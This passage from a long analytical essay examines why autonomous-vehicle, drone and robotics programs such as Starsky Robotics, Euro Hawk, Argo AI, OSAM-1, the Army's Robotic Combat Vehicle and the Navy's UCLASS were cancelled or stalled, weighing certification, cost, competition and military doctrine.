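But Seltz-Axmacher also gave a reason why later nines may take more work. The better a system gets, he wrote, the harder it is to find examples of situations it cannot handle, and the more accurate the data have to be. When a fleet has to drive ten times as far to find each new failure, the work per nine stays constant only if the fleet grows or simulation replaces the extra driving. Tesla could collect data from a very large number of customers' cars, whereas Starsky had three trucks. The assumption of equal work per nine may therefore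 be fair for a rich company but too optimistic for a small one.

Starsky's closure is weaker evidence of how hard the nines are than its founder's essay suggests. The company avoided many rare situations by having remote drivers handle city streets. It ran out of money after a $20 million funding round collapsed in November 2019, and its founder, Seltz-Axmacher, mostly blamed timing. Trucking was in a recession, investors disliked the idea of running a trucking company, and they had lost interest in the whole field when the promised breakthroughs did not come. The last reason connects the closure to the nines, but only indirectly, through investors who had expected faster progress. A founder also has reason to blame the state of the field for his company's failure. His forecast that nobody should bet a business on safe AI decision makers was wrong about Waymo, which opened its driverless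 service to the public the same year he made it.

He also wrote that heavy spending on safety "didn't translate for investors". A truck that has become ten times less likely to crash looks the same in a demonstration as it did before, so the company has little to show investors for the money.

### Certification in the air

Aviation regulators usually require proof of safety before an aircraft enters service. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show this, since the 3/*p* rule would require three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead analyze and document how each component can fail, and regulators check the analysis.

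Euro Hawk was a German version of the Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone. Northrop Grumman built the aircraft, the European company EADS supplied equipment for intercepting signals, and Germany planned to spend about €1.2 billion on a fleet to replace aging crewed aircraft. Thomas de Maizière, the defense minister, stopped the project in May 2013. The trade press article *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (AIN, 2013) quotes his state secretary as saying, "The demonstrator could not be certified."

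The Euro Hawk drone had no system to prevent collisions with airliners, according to German press reports cited in AFP's *Germany cancels 'Euro Hawk' drone programme* (2013), so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would certify it only for flights over unpopulated areas. The project also lacked construction documents for some 120 components, according to the German broadcaster DW's *Chronicle*. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that Northrop Grumman was unwilling to provide certain technical documents. Germany could have run its own tests to replace the missing data, but DW put the cost at hundreds of millions of euros.

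The manufacturers disputed this. They said the full system had performed flawlessly and safely throughout its flight tests, and that reports of flight control problems and excessive certification costs were inaccurate. Even if the system did perform flawlessly, a few months of flights by one aircraft provide very little evidence about failures that should be extremely rare.

Euro Hawk was cancelled partly over cost, because more money could have paid for the missing data. The German defense ministry conceded that it had known about the certification trouble since 2011, and it kept spending for more than a year afterward. DW's *Auditor slams Euro Hawk project* (2013) reports that federal auditors later put the total at €668 million, compared with €508 million in earlier press reports. The ministry could have learned what evidence a certifier would need in 2011, or before it signed the contract.

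A European study of smaller airline crews ran into the same obstacle without building anything. Airliners fly with at least two pilots, and in 2021 EASA began a project to find out whether better automation could allow fewer. It considered having one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rested, with both on duty for takeoff and landing, and having one pilot fly the whole trip. The project's final risk assessment, Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, is dated June 5, 2025. Two weeks later, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the conclusion that, with present cockpits and within the limits of the research, a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

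AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that present cockpit technology could not adequately reduce. A lone pilot might fall ill, tire or doze off, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. Even the cruise-only arrangement did not meet the standard. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes a pause until cockpits have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. The effort has therefore stalled rather than been cancelled, and "rules out" in AFM's headline is too strong.

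The researchers found that nobody could show one pilot is as safe as two, not that one is more dangerous. In airline regulation, that lack of proof is enough to prevent a change. American states have instead let self-driving car companies expand in steps while evidence accumulates. If Arizona had required 275 million miles without a death before allowing paying passengers, Waymo could not have opened its service there in 2020, because no company had driven close to that distance.

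## Cost, competition and the sponsor's other options

Germany ended Euro Hawk rather than pay for the tests it still needed. Sponsors who do this often say the program had become too expensive, which can mean three things. The program may have cost more than planned, as Aquila did, which is called cost growth. Each machine may cost too much for the job it does, even if the program stayed within budget. Or the sponsor may think the price is fair but have a better use for the money.

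### When it pays to continue

A rational sponsor compares the remaining cost, *C*, with the expected payoff, *p* × *V*, where *V* is the payoff from a finished machine and *p* is the chance of finishing it. Continuing makes sense if *p* × *V* exceeds *C* by more than the sponsor could gain by using the same money and people elsewhere. Past spending should not affect the decision, because stopping will not bring the money back.

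Suppose a program needs another $6 billion and would be worth $15 billion if it succeeded. The expected payoff covers the remaining cost only if the chance of success is at least 40 percent. With a 30 percent chance, the expected payoff is $4.5 billion, so the sponsor should stop. With a 60 percent chance, it is $9 billion, and the sponsor should continue unless another project would yield a net gain of more than $3 billion from the same resources. The amount already spent, whether $1 billion or $20 billion, should not affect the decision.

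Sponsors often find past spending hard to ignore. In May 2025 the US Army stopped production of the M10 Booker, a crewed light tank that proved too heavy for its purpose. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll called the decision to buy it "a classic example of sunk cost fallacy", according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

Past spending still helps predict the remaining cost, though. An estimate that has doubled once may double again, and if the remaining cost in the example is really $12 billion, even a 60 percent chance of success is too low to justify continuing. A sponsor who accepts each new estimate can apply the rule correctly every year and still spend far more than the machine is worth.

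Delay lowers the value of the payoff. To a sponsor who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $15 billion that arrives five years late is worth about $9.3 billion. With a 60 percent chance of success, the expected payoff is then $5.6 billion, which no longer covers $6 billion spent today.

A competitor's lead also lowers the payoff, because the leader may take the best customers and push down prices. If the payoff in the example falls from $15 billion to $9 billion, a program with a 60 percent chance of success is worth $5.4 billion, and the sponsor should stop even though its engineers and machine are as good as before. If the payoff falls to $5 billion, the sponsor should stop even if success is certain. This may partly explain why firms leave a field once a leader emerges. General Motors, for instance, mentioned growing competition when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

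A rival's success also proves that the task is possible, which should raise the follower's estimate of its own chances. But with a payoff of $9 billion, the chance would have to rise from 60 percent to more than 67 percent to make up for the loss. The follower may also gain the option to buy or license the leader's technology.

The simple rule undervalues long shots because it treats the $6 billion as a single bet. Suppose the first $1 billion pays for a trial that will reveal whether the machine can work, and there is a 30 percent chance that it can. If it can, the sponsor spends the other $5 billion for a payoff of $15 billion. The expected gain is 0.3 × (15 − 5) − 1, or $2 billion, so the trial is worth running even though committing the whole $6 billion at the start is not. This is the reasoning behind the Pentagon's technology demonstrations. It fails if the trial comes late, as Aquila's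 did, or if the result is ambiguous.

Nobody knows *p* or *V*, and a sponsor who wants to leave can always choose pessimistic values. A sponsor's actions before and after the decision are often better evidence of its reasons than its explanation.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

In 2019 the US Army planned a family of robotic vehicles to scout ahead of its crewed armor and guard its flanks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a light version of up to 10 tons, a medium one of up to 20 and a heavy one of up to 30. Soldiers in crewed vehicles would control the robots, and the Army hoped better software might eventually let one soldier control several. The Army classed the light version as expendable, meaning it expected to lose some in battle.

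By March 2024 the Army had reduced the family to one vehicle on a common chassis. Four companies were competing to build it under agreements worth about $24.7 million (John, 2023, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*). The Army planned to choose one company around March 2025, decide on production in fiscal year 2027 and equip the first unit in 2028.

In early March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that, according to industry sources, Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition. At about the same time, Army leaders put the vehicle on a list of cuts, as part of an exercise to move 8 percent of the budget to higher priorities. The Army did not award the contract, and on May 1 Major General Glenn Dean, who ran its ground combat vehicle programs, wrote to his staff that development would stop.

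An Army official gave the outlet two reasons. The service did not want to depend on a single vendor or to "pay almost $3 million per copy". That price matters especially for a machine that the Army expects to lose. Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle* reported that Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Driscoll the decision was "terribly unfair and a real mistake".

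In August 2025 the Army asked companies about a cheaper robotic vehicle, costing less than $650,000, so that it could buy four for the price of one old robot. According to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025), the vehicle had to carry more than 2,200 pounds for at least 140 miles and reach 34 miles per hour on roads. Soldiers would drive it by remote control, and its software could also make it follow set waypoints or trail a leader. The same month, the Army gave three companies a total of $15.5 million to put their commercial self-driving software on infantry vehicles it already owned, according to John's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (2025).

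The Congressional Research Service concluded that the Army was taking the program in a "less costly direction" more than cancelling it. It still counts as a cancellation under the definition used here, because the Army ended the competition before any unit had the vehicle. A price ceiling in a notice to industry does not show that anyone can build the vehicle for that price. Outrider also had a low target price, and it never reached production.

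By July 2026, Army leaders had also narrowed their autonomy work to breaching obstacles, carrying supplies and firing weapons at a distance, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). The four companies in the breaching program face a trial with an Army unit in early 2027, meant to inform a production decision.

Ukraine's experience suggests that cheap ground robots are worth having for carrying supplies. DefenseScoop (2026) cites a Ukrainian press release reporting more than 7,000 robot missions at the front in January 2026, including deliveries and some combat. Ukraine's defense ministry has reason to promote its robots, and the Pentagon could not have had these figures in May 2025. Still, they weaken the argument that the Army gave up on the RCV because ground robots have no use in war.

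### Argo AI

In 2017, Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, which was developing Level 4 driving systems. From 2020, Ford and Volkswagen held equal stakes that together made up a majority. Ford announced on October 26, 2022 that it was winding the company down, and recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its investment.

In Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), chief executive Jim Farley told analysts that he still believed in Level 4, but that it would take a very long time. He cited an estimate that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in it and said that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Ford would instead spend its money on driver assistance, including Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away from the road in certain conditions but may require the driver to take over. Several hundred Argo employees would move to that work, so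 Ford partly absorbed Argo.

In the transcript of Ford's *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), chief financial officer John Lawler told analysts that Ford, which had $32 billion in cash, was "not capital constrained". He wanted a sizable return soon rather than one with a "long arc", and he expected Level 4 to take more than five years to produce a meaningful business. Doug Field, who led advanced product development, said that the scarce resource was talented engineers. A company with plenty of cash can therefore still have to choose between projects, because the same engineers cannot work on both.

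Farley named other costs that better software would not remove. A robotaxi company has to build depots, map every area it serves, buy a large fleet and provide cars with human drivers for weather the robotaxis cannot handle.

How much a rival's lead mattered is less clear. One analyst asked Farley what had changed, since he had thought Argo might not be far behind the companies that believed they were close to a solution. Farley replied that other factors together mattered more than whether Ford was ahead or behind. But in a written statement quoted by Fortune (2022), he also said that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves", an option that depends on another company succeeding.

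Chief executives prefer to describe a retreat as a choice, so Ford's account needs checking against what others did. Farley said that Ford had looked for partners and outside funding, and that going public had become much harder for Argo. Evidently no one was willing to keep the company going on terms Ford would accept. That supports Ford's low estimate of the payoff, though investors in late 2022 may have been avoiding any project with a distant return. Volkswagen also left, and Fortune's sources said that Ford's decision led it to do so. When one partner leaves, the other has to cover the full remaining cost, which can make a worthwhile project no longer worth funding.

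Ford's alternative has also taken longer than it expected. In 2022 Farley said the Level 3 system would arrive with a new generation of electric cars, which he expected between 2023 and 2025. Ford now plans to offer it in 2028 (Claims Journal, *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028*, 2026). Denning (2025), in *Will Ford's Massive EV Charge Be Another Dead End?*, reports a write-down of $19.5 billion on Ford's retreat from electric vehicles, about seven times its loss on Argo.

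This shows that a sponsor can be as optimistic about the alternative as it once was about the program it is ending, but it does not prove that Ford should have kept Argo. Transport Topics reported that in January 2026 Field did not rule out a robotaxi business with a partner.

### OSAM-1

NASA's OSAM-1 was a spacecraft with robotic arms, designed to approach the satellite Landsat 7 on its own, take hold of it and refuel it under remote control from the ground. Landsat 7 launched in 1999, and its designers had not planned for refueling.

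*NASA's Efforts to Demonstrate Robotic Servicing of On-Orbit Satellites* (2023), an audit by NASA's inspector general, traces how the cost and launch date changed.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned launch |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | $626 million to $753 million | June to December 2020 |
| Mid-2020 | $1.78 billion | September 2025 |
| April 2022 | $2.05 billion | December 2026 |
| July 2023 | $2.1 billion to $2.17 billion | March to June 2027 |

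In April 2017 the launch was expected in 38 to 44 months. In July 2023 it was still at least 44 months away. Congress had provided about $1.48 billion by then, and the mission needed another $620 million to $690 million, roughly the 2017 estimate for the whole mission. A sponsor who ignored past spending, as the rule requires, would have faced much the same bill and wait as six years earlier, and the past estimates would have given reason to doubt the new ones.

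Some of the growth came from added work. In 2019 NASA officials told the project to include SPIDER, a third robotic arm that would assemble an antenna and manufacture a ten-meter beam in orbit. To make room for it, managers approved a cost reserve of 15 percent instead of the 25 percent recommended by the NASA center running the project. The inspector general mainly blamed Maxar, which was building SPIDER and the body of the spacecraft, both about two years late. Maxar had thought a spacecraft model designed for orbits 22,000 miles up would need only minor changes to work at 440 miles, and its officials admitted to auditors that they had underestimated the job.

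Maxar Space Systems' *Response to NASA OIG Report IG-24-002* (2024), written by its lawyer, objects that the auditors spent about an hour with Maxar's staff and played down the pandemic. It adds that NASA's own refueling equipment was late enough to prevent a launch even if Maxar had delivered on time. NASA attributed more than half of the 2022 increase, about $165 million, to the pandemic, but the estimate had already passed $1.7 billion before NASA counted any pandemic costs. Maxar's point about the refueling equipment is stronger, since the auditors themselves found problems with its laser sensor and the electronics for its arms.

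NASA announced the cancellation of OSAM-1 on March 1, 2024. NASA's *On-orbit Servicing, Assembly, and Manufacturing 1 (OSAM-1)* cites technical, cost and schedule problems, as well as the industry's move away from refueling satellites that were not built for it, which left the project without a committed partner. Congress then provided another $227 million and told NASA to see whether a reduced mission could launch in 2026. NASA concluded that the reduced mission carried significant risk and would do little for the servicing industry, and it began shutting the project down on October 1.

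Without a partner, the payoff is lower regardless of the state of the robot. Earlier decisions support NASA on this point. When project staff looked for a substitute in case Landsat 7 failed, they found three suitable satellites, but the NASA officials who ran them declined to offer any. Landsat 7 was available because its operators had planned to retire it, and NASA was paying about $482,000 a month to keep it working until the robot arrived.

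Senator Van Hollen's office published a letter arguing the other way. It said that no existing American mission, public or commercial, demonstrated the same technology, and that private companies might not have an incentive to develop it. This argument is serious because, if servicing satellites would benefit everyone but no single company could profit from being first, the lack of a commercial partner is a reason for the government to pay and doesn't prove that the technology is worthless. NASA would have to reply that refueling satellites built without a fuel port was the wrong thing to demonstrate, because future satellites could have one.

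### Cost as a symptom of technical trouble

An engineer might say that all of these sponsors stopped because of technical failure rather than cost. On this view, a machine that does not work needs more testing and more staff, which raises costs until the budget office cancels it for being too expensive.

Cost growth mostly results from technical problems. OSAM-1's overruns came largely from hardware and software that took longer than planned, and the Medium Range drone's "affordability" problem had similar origins. Budget decisions can also cause technical delays. NASA told OSAM-1's managers to plan for the same budget every year, although spacecraft projects usually need the most money in the middle. The auditors noted that flat funding can push critical tests later in a project and make delays more likely. OSAM-1's thin reserve also left less money for fixing problems when they appeared.

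The objection is weaker for unit price. The RCV's software was poor off the road. The Congressional Research Service's January 2025 version of its report quotes an Army official who called the technology "not that great" and said soldiers often had to step in. If one soldier could have controlled several robots, each would have been worth more, and the Army might have accepted a higher price. But good software would not have made a ten-ton vehicle cheap. When the Army started again, rather than wait for better autonomy, it asked for a less expensive vehicle that soldiers could drive by remote control.

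Argo is the hardest of the three to classify. Lawler told analysts that the technology for profitable Level 4 service would take much longer than Ford had expected. If it had been ready in 2022, Ford would probably have been much more reluctant to leave. But Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver by then, so Level 4 was possible in at least one place. Ford doubted, for both technical and commercial reasons, that it could expand such a service widely enough to earn back the cost of the fleets and depots.

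NASA requested no money for OSAM-1 in its fiscal year 2018 budget, and proposed restructuring the project to cut its cost and make it more useful to private industry. This was before the project's estimated cost passed $1 billion and before NASA added SPIDER. For 2020 NASA proposed turning the mission into a ground demonstration. Congress refused, and from 2018 to 2021 it gave the project $764 million, although NASA had asked for only $224 million. NASA had therefore judged the mission a poor use of its money years before most of the technical trouble appeared. By 2023 OSAM-1 was taking up half the budget of NASA's technology demonstration program.

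## Doctrine: machines that fit nobody's mission

A machine that works can be as unwanted as OSAM-1 was at NASA, because it may do a job that nobody in the organization wants done, or one that people there already do and want to keep. The US Navy has been trying since 1999 to put a combat drone on its aircraft carriers. A prototype landed on one in 2013, but no combat drone has entered service on a carrier, and the Navy is now building a tanker drone.

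### The carrier drone's changing job

In 1999, the Navy and DARPA started to study a drone that would fly into defended airspace and find targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015). Crewed aircraft would still carry out strikes, jamming and the destruction of air defenses. The Air Force was working with DARPA on a combat drone of its own.

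At the end of 2002 the Pentagon's civilian leaders ordered the two services to merge their projects. The joint program was far more ambitious, with a drone that would strike targets and suppress air defenses deep inside enemy territory, but it had little support. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* records that Congress cut the Air Force's funding for it by almost half in the 2005 budget. The Pentagon then moved the program's money from DARPA to the Air Force and ended the program in 2006. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, while the Pentagon told the Navy to develop a long-range carrier drone that could refuel in the air.

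The Navy first had to find out whether a combat drone could operate from a carrier. It paid Northrop Grumman to build the X-47B, which flew in 2011 and made its first carrier landing in July 2013. The demonstration succeeded and cost the Navy more than $1.4 billion.

By then the military had already scaled back its plans. In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the military body that approves what the services may ask for, had endorsed UCLASS, a drone meant to survive in heavily defended airspace and carry out precision strikes. In December 2012, seven months before the X-47B's landing, the council rewrote the requirement and made affordability the top priority. It set a limit of $150 million on the cost of the aircraft needed to maintain one patrol 600 nautical miles from the ship. The weapons load fell from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000, and the drone would fly mainly where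 it was unlikely to be shot at.

| Date | Program | Job | Airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Navy study with DARPA | Find targets for crewed aircraft | Defended |
| 2003 | Joint program with the Air Force | Strike, suppress air defenses, jam, watch | Deep in enemy territory |
| 2006 | Navy program that included the X-47B | Strike and surveillance | Heavily defended |
| 2011 | UCLASS as first approved | Surveillance and precision strike | Heavily defended |
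| 2012 | UCLASS as revised | Surveillance and light strikes | Undefended or lightly defended |
| 2016 | Tanker, later named MQ-25 | Refuel crewed aircraft, with some surveillance | Mostly undefended |

Navy officials said they could field a simple version first and improve it later, but critics doubted that the design would allow it. The Navy wanted the drone to stay up for at least 14 hours without refueling, so that it could cover the 12 hours a day when the carrier's deck was closed. Robert Martinage, a former senior Navy official, told Congress that this much endurance would leave the aircraft with less survivability, fewer weapons and less room for growth. *The Next Carrier Air Wing*, published by CSBA, the think tank where Martinage worked, estimated that it would take four or more of the cheaper drones to hit as many targets as one stealthy drone.

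Congress sided with the critics. For fiscal year 2016 it more than doubled the Navy's request for UCLASS and directed the Navy to develop a drone that could penetrate defended airspace. In its next budget proposal, in February 2016, the Pentagon requested no money for UCLASS and replaced it with an uncrewed tanker.

### What the Navy cancelled and what it kept

The Pentagon cancelled a joint program in 2006 and UCLASS in 2016, ending the plan for a stealthy drone that would attack defended targets from a carrier. The Navy kept the idea of a large carrier-based drone but made it a tanker. By the definitions used here, the 2016 change was partly an absorption, because the tanker drew on the Navy's work on controlling such an aircraft. However, Boeing builds the tanker, and a different company made the X-47B.

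The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) describes a tanker meant to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. Super Hornet fighters now do this work with refueling pods, and the MQ-25 would free them for combat. Boeing won the contract in 2018, flew a company-owned demonstrator in 2019 and used it to refuel another aircraft in 2021. The Navy had planned to fly the first developmental MQ-25 in 2021, but it did not fly until April 2026. The Pentagon now estimates that the tanker could enter service in 2029, four years later than first planned, and blames production problems, changes to the schedule and a labor strike.

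The MQ-25 program is stalled but well funded. The Navy plans to buy 76 aircraft, and the Pentagon puts the total cost at $19.4 billion. In May 2026, a month after the first flight, the Navy approved low-rate production, although flight tests are due to continue until the end of fiscal year 2029. GAO warned that ordering aircraft before the tests are complete risks higher costs and further delay. The Pentagon also ordered the Hunter drone before its tests were complete.

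Navy officials call the MQ-25 a "pathfinder" for a future in which drones do several jobs on a carrier. If they are right, the strike drone may return through another program. For now, the Navy has returned to something close to its 1999 idea of a drone that helps crewed aircraft attack.

### Doctrine or affordability

Turner and Wickert (2016), in the National Defense University paper *Innovation Lost*, blame the Navy after ruling out other explanations. The X-47B had shown that the technology worked. The program had a path from research to purchase, with an approved requirement, four interested companies and a Congress eager to fund it. They conclude that the obstacle was resistance from an organization built around crewed strike aircraft. They draw on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that "real innovations are those that alter core tasks" and that organizations often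 use new machines for old tasks. Many navies, for instance, first used airplanes as scouts for battleships and only later massed them on carriers as a weapon in their own right.

The best evidence for this view is the 2016 budget proposal, which dropped UCLASS while adding Super Hornets and speeding up purchases of the F-35, both of which are crewed strike fighters. The Navy also planned to spend about as much on developing the tanker as it had expected in 2011 to spend on UCLASS, so the change did not save much development money, at least on paper.

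But cost shouldn't be ruled out so quickly. The X-47B showed that a drone could land on a carrier, but not that anyone could build a stealthy, long-range, armed version cheaply. Turner and Wickert themselves calculate that a patrol would need two aircraft, which caps the price at $75 million each, for performance close to that of crewed stealth fighters that cost substantially more. Congress's offer covered research in a single budget, while the cap applied to every aircraft the Navy would later buy. Even Representative Randy Forbes, the strike drone's leading supporter in the House, accepted after the decision that cost constraints ruled it out for the time being. The Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare had defended the 2012 cut by saying that "we can't afford to start programs that we can't finish."

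The two Air Force authors were writing about the Navy only weeks after the decision, and they might also have been quick to see it as stubborn. The requirements council approved the first cut and the Pentagon's civilian leaders made the second, so the Navy did not act alone.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a price ceiling partly reflects how much the buyer wants the aircraft. The strike drone could not have met the Pentagon's $75 million ceiling, but a service that badly wanted it would have fought for a higher one. The Navy has stayed with the MQ-25 through a four-year delay and an estimated cost of $255.8 million per aircraft. That figure is not directly comparable to the UCLASS ceiling, which left out development and construction. Still, the Navy has kept the tanker's job the same for ten years, whereas the carrier drone's job had previously changed about every three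 or four.

Barry Posen argues that civilians have to impose new doctrine on armed forces and need "mavericks" in uniform to help them. Congress pushed hard on UCLASS and lost, and Turner and Wickert found no officer influential enough to fill that role. Other scholars think rivalry between services drives change, but the Air Force had left to pursue its own bomber, so the Navy had no competitor for the mission.

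### Service identity

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald offer a general explanation of such cases in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), arguing that the identities of the armed services, along with a few widely shared beliefs, have determined which unmanned systems get funded. Schneider's *Investing in Emerging Technologies* (2023) gives a short version of the argument. Each service has an idea of its purpose, which its dominant group of specialists, such as fighter pilots, defends. An unmanned system that threatens that idea will probably fail, and one without an advocate inside a service will probably stagnate.

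The theory implies that services prefer crewed vehicles first, then uncrewed munitions and support equipment, and uncrewed vehicles last. In the 1970s, for example, the Air Force resisted cruise missiles because it might lose a new crewed bomber, the B-1, as a result. The Navy accepted ballistic missiles only when Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led its nuclear submarine program, saw them as a way to promote the submarine. An uncrewed tanker, which supports fighters, ranks above an uncrewed bomber, which would compete with them.

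Two beliefs can override a military service's identity. One is that technology advances in revolutions and that the first country to exploit each one wins. The other is that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so the military should take people out of danger. These beliefs need people to champion them, and an outside shock such as a war helps. Competition between services can also override identity. Air Force leaders took up ballistic missiles partly to keep them from the Army, and the rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán recalled that they called missiles "pilotless aircraft" for that reason.

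Schneider also finds that programs shared between services almost never win enough support within any one of them to last. The joint combat drone, which survived about three years, fits this pattern, as do Hunter and Outrider. But sharing also added requirements to Outrider, so it is hard to tell how much of these failures came from lack of support and how much from bad engineering.

More generally, the theory can fit almost any outcome. Identity can explain why a service rejects a drone, and a rival, a champion or a war can explain why it adopts one. Testing the theory would require specifying in advance how strong a rival or a shock must be to overcome identity.

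Robert Coventry's 2026 review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, published under the same title in the CIA's journal, calls the argument exceptional but complains that the book almost ignores the CIA, which was behind the Predator's forerunner. Coventry writes that looking only at the armed services leaves the book's thesis "untested against its most promising case." The CIA has no corps of fighter pilots to protect, so its record could show whether an organization without that identity treats drones differently. Carl Rhodes, in another review with the same title, accepts that culture was a greater barrier than arguments about capability alone would suggest. He would give more weight to what commanders needed, especially in wartime, when culture and procurement rules matter less.

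### Who paid for the early drones

Thomas Ehrhard, a retired Air Force colonel, told an audience that the Air Force had contributed two thirds of all American spending on drones from 1954 to 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished*. His account seems to contradict the story that pilots blocked drones, and the magazine concluded that fighter pilots had not resisted them at all.

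The Air Force's share of drone funding depends on whether intelligence programs are counted. Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, found that the intelligence budget was the largest contributor between about 1960 and 2000, paying for more than 40 percent. That was twice as much as the next contributor, so the Air Force's own budget covered at most about a fifth. Ehrhard raises the Air Force's share to more than 60 percent by including the intelligence programs, because the Air Force helped develop every major one and operated them all. It is reasonable to credit the Air Force with that work, but because the intelligence budget funded those programs, they don't show that the Air Force would give up its own aircraft to pay for drones.

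The most successful early drone was the Lightning Bug, a jet with cameras that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command flew over China and Vietnam. It completed thousands of missions over Southeast Asia. In December 1972, when bad weather ruled out other methods, the Air Force relied on drones for almost all its pictures of bomb damage. The National Reconnaissance Office, a secret agency that ran spy satellites, had paid to develop the Lightning Bug. Ehrhard calls the agency a "rich uncle" and argues that its money did harm in the long run because the Air Force never developed its own supporters of drones, from the flight line to the chief of staff. The Air Force disbanded its drone group in 1979 and did not form another drone squadron until 1995.

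Ehrhard thinks several obstacles mattered more than pilots' prejudice. Satellites, crewed spy planes and long-range missiles could do much of the same work. Before satellite navigation, drones had no cheap way to fix their position accurately. Missile treaties restricted armed drones, and air traffic rules restricted all drones. The intelligence agencies, enthusiastic about drones in the 1960s, also lost interest as satellites improved. This partly answers Coventry's question, because organizations without a pilot culture also dropped drones when something better came along.

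Ehrhard was working for the Air Force's chief of staff when his study appeared, and the Air Force Association published it, so he had some reason to defend the service. But *The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program*, which he wrote with Work in 2007, urged the Navy to build the stealthy, refuelable carrier drone that it later gave up.

Ehrhard also agrees with Schneider that a system needs a service that wants to own it. In 1993 the Pentagon moved control of reconnaissance budgets from the services to the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office. The office backed drones energetically, but it made enemies of the services and of the contractors and members of Congress who favored the crewed U-2 spy plane. Many experts thought the stealthy DarkStar, a drone from this period, could not be built within its $10 million price ceiling, and after the crash no service defended it.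 Ehrhard believes that if the Air Force had had more say, it would probably have built a better version for $30 million to $40 million. Congress ended the office's experiment in 1998, and the services got their budgets back.

### Adoption capacity

An organization may want a new machine but lack what Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls the "adoption capacity" to use it. In his theory, how quickly a military takes up a new technology depends on how much the technology costs and how much the organization has to change to use it at scale. An expensive machine that fits existing units can spread quickly in a rich military, while a cheap one that requires new units, careers and training may spread slowly.

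The two carrier drones differ greatly on the second count. The MQ-25 uses the same refueling pod as the Super Hornet and does a job the fleet already does. Even so, the Navy has had to fit control stations into its carriers, and none was fully ready for the aircraft until the *Theodore Roosevelt* in 2026. The strike drone would have required much more. Martinage argued that it would save billions because the Navy, with no pilots to train, could buy about half as many aircraft as it would with crews and fly them less than half as often. But those savings, the drone's main economic advantage, would have come from shrinking the community that had to adopt it, which threatened the careers of the people who would have introduced it.

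Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes how these barriers work now. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The commander of the aviation brigade involved said missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the aircraft worked alone. The Army later gave Apache units their own Shadow drones, but as a temporary replacement for retired scout helicopters and to help the pilots see more. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center rejected a larger investment in drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

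The Shadow was by then becoming obsolete, and some units went to war without theirs. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025, and Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. So doctrine can also keep a poor program going, if the machine fits the existing way of working and officers gain more from reporting success than from admitting failure. Steckler's account is firsthand, so it is more reliable about his squadron than about the whole Army.

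His other example is Replicator, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedure was largely to blame. The program had no budget of its own and used the military services' money, so the services insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers from the services picked the machines, and two offices then shared responsibility for the Switchblade.

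Replicator makes it harder to draw a simple lesson from Ehrhard's history. The reconnaissance office of the 1990s took budgets away from the services and lost their support, while Replicator left the money with them and was held up by their procedures. The Pentagon has since given single executives control of whole groups of systems and abolished the formal requirements process through which the Navy had scaled back UCLASS. Steckler warns that companies could at least learn what the military needed from the old process, slow as it was. He expects a major war to remove most of the cultural and bureaucratic barriers, as happened in Ukraine, where commanders at first looked down on small racing-style drones. But new doctrine, training and supply would still take time, which a war might not allow.

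### The Automated Highway System

Civilian programs can lack an owner too. In 1991 Congress told the US Department of Transportation to develop a prototype highway on which cars would drive themselves. The department set up a consortium of nine organizations, including General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and California's transportation department. The consortium had three years to stage a demonstration and seven to choose a design. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that supporters expected automated roads to carry up to three times as many cars and hoped to open them to the public by 2020.

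The consortium held its demonstration in San Diego in August 1997, as planned, and the department stopped funding the consortium soon afterward. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), by a committee the department had asked for advice, explains that officials apparently wanted to move to safety technology that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings. The law that funded the research also expired in late 1997, and the temporary extension left a shortfall, which hastened the decision. The demonstration probably had little effect on the decision, since the department had requested the review in June, two months before the cars ran, as Menzies, who managed the committee's study, notes.

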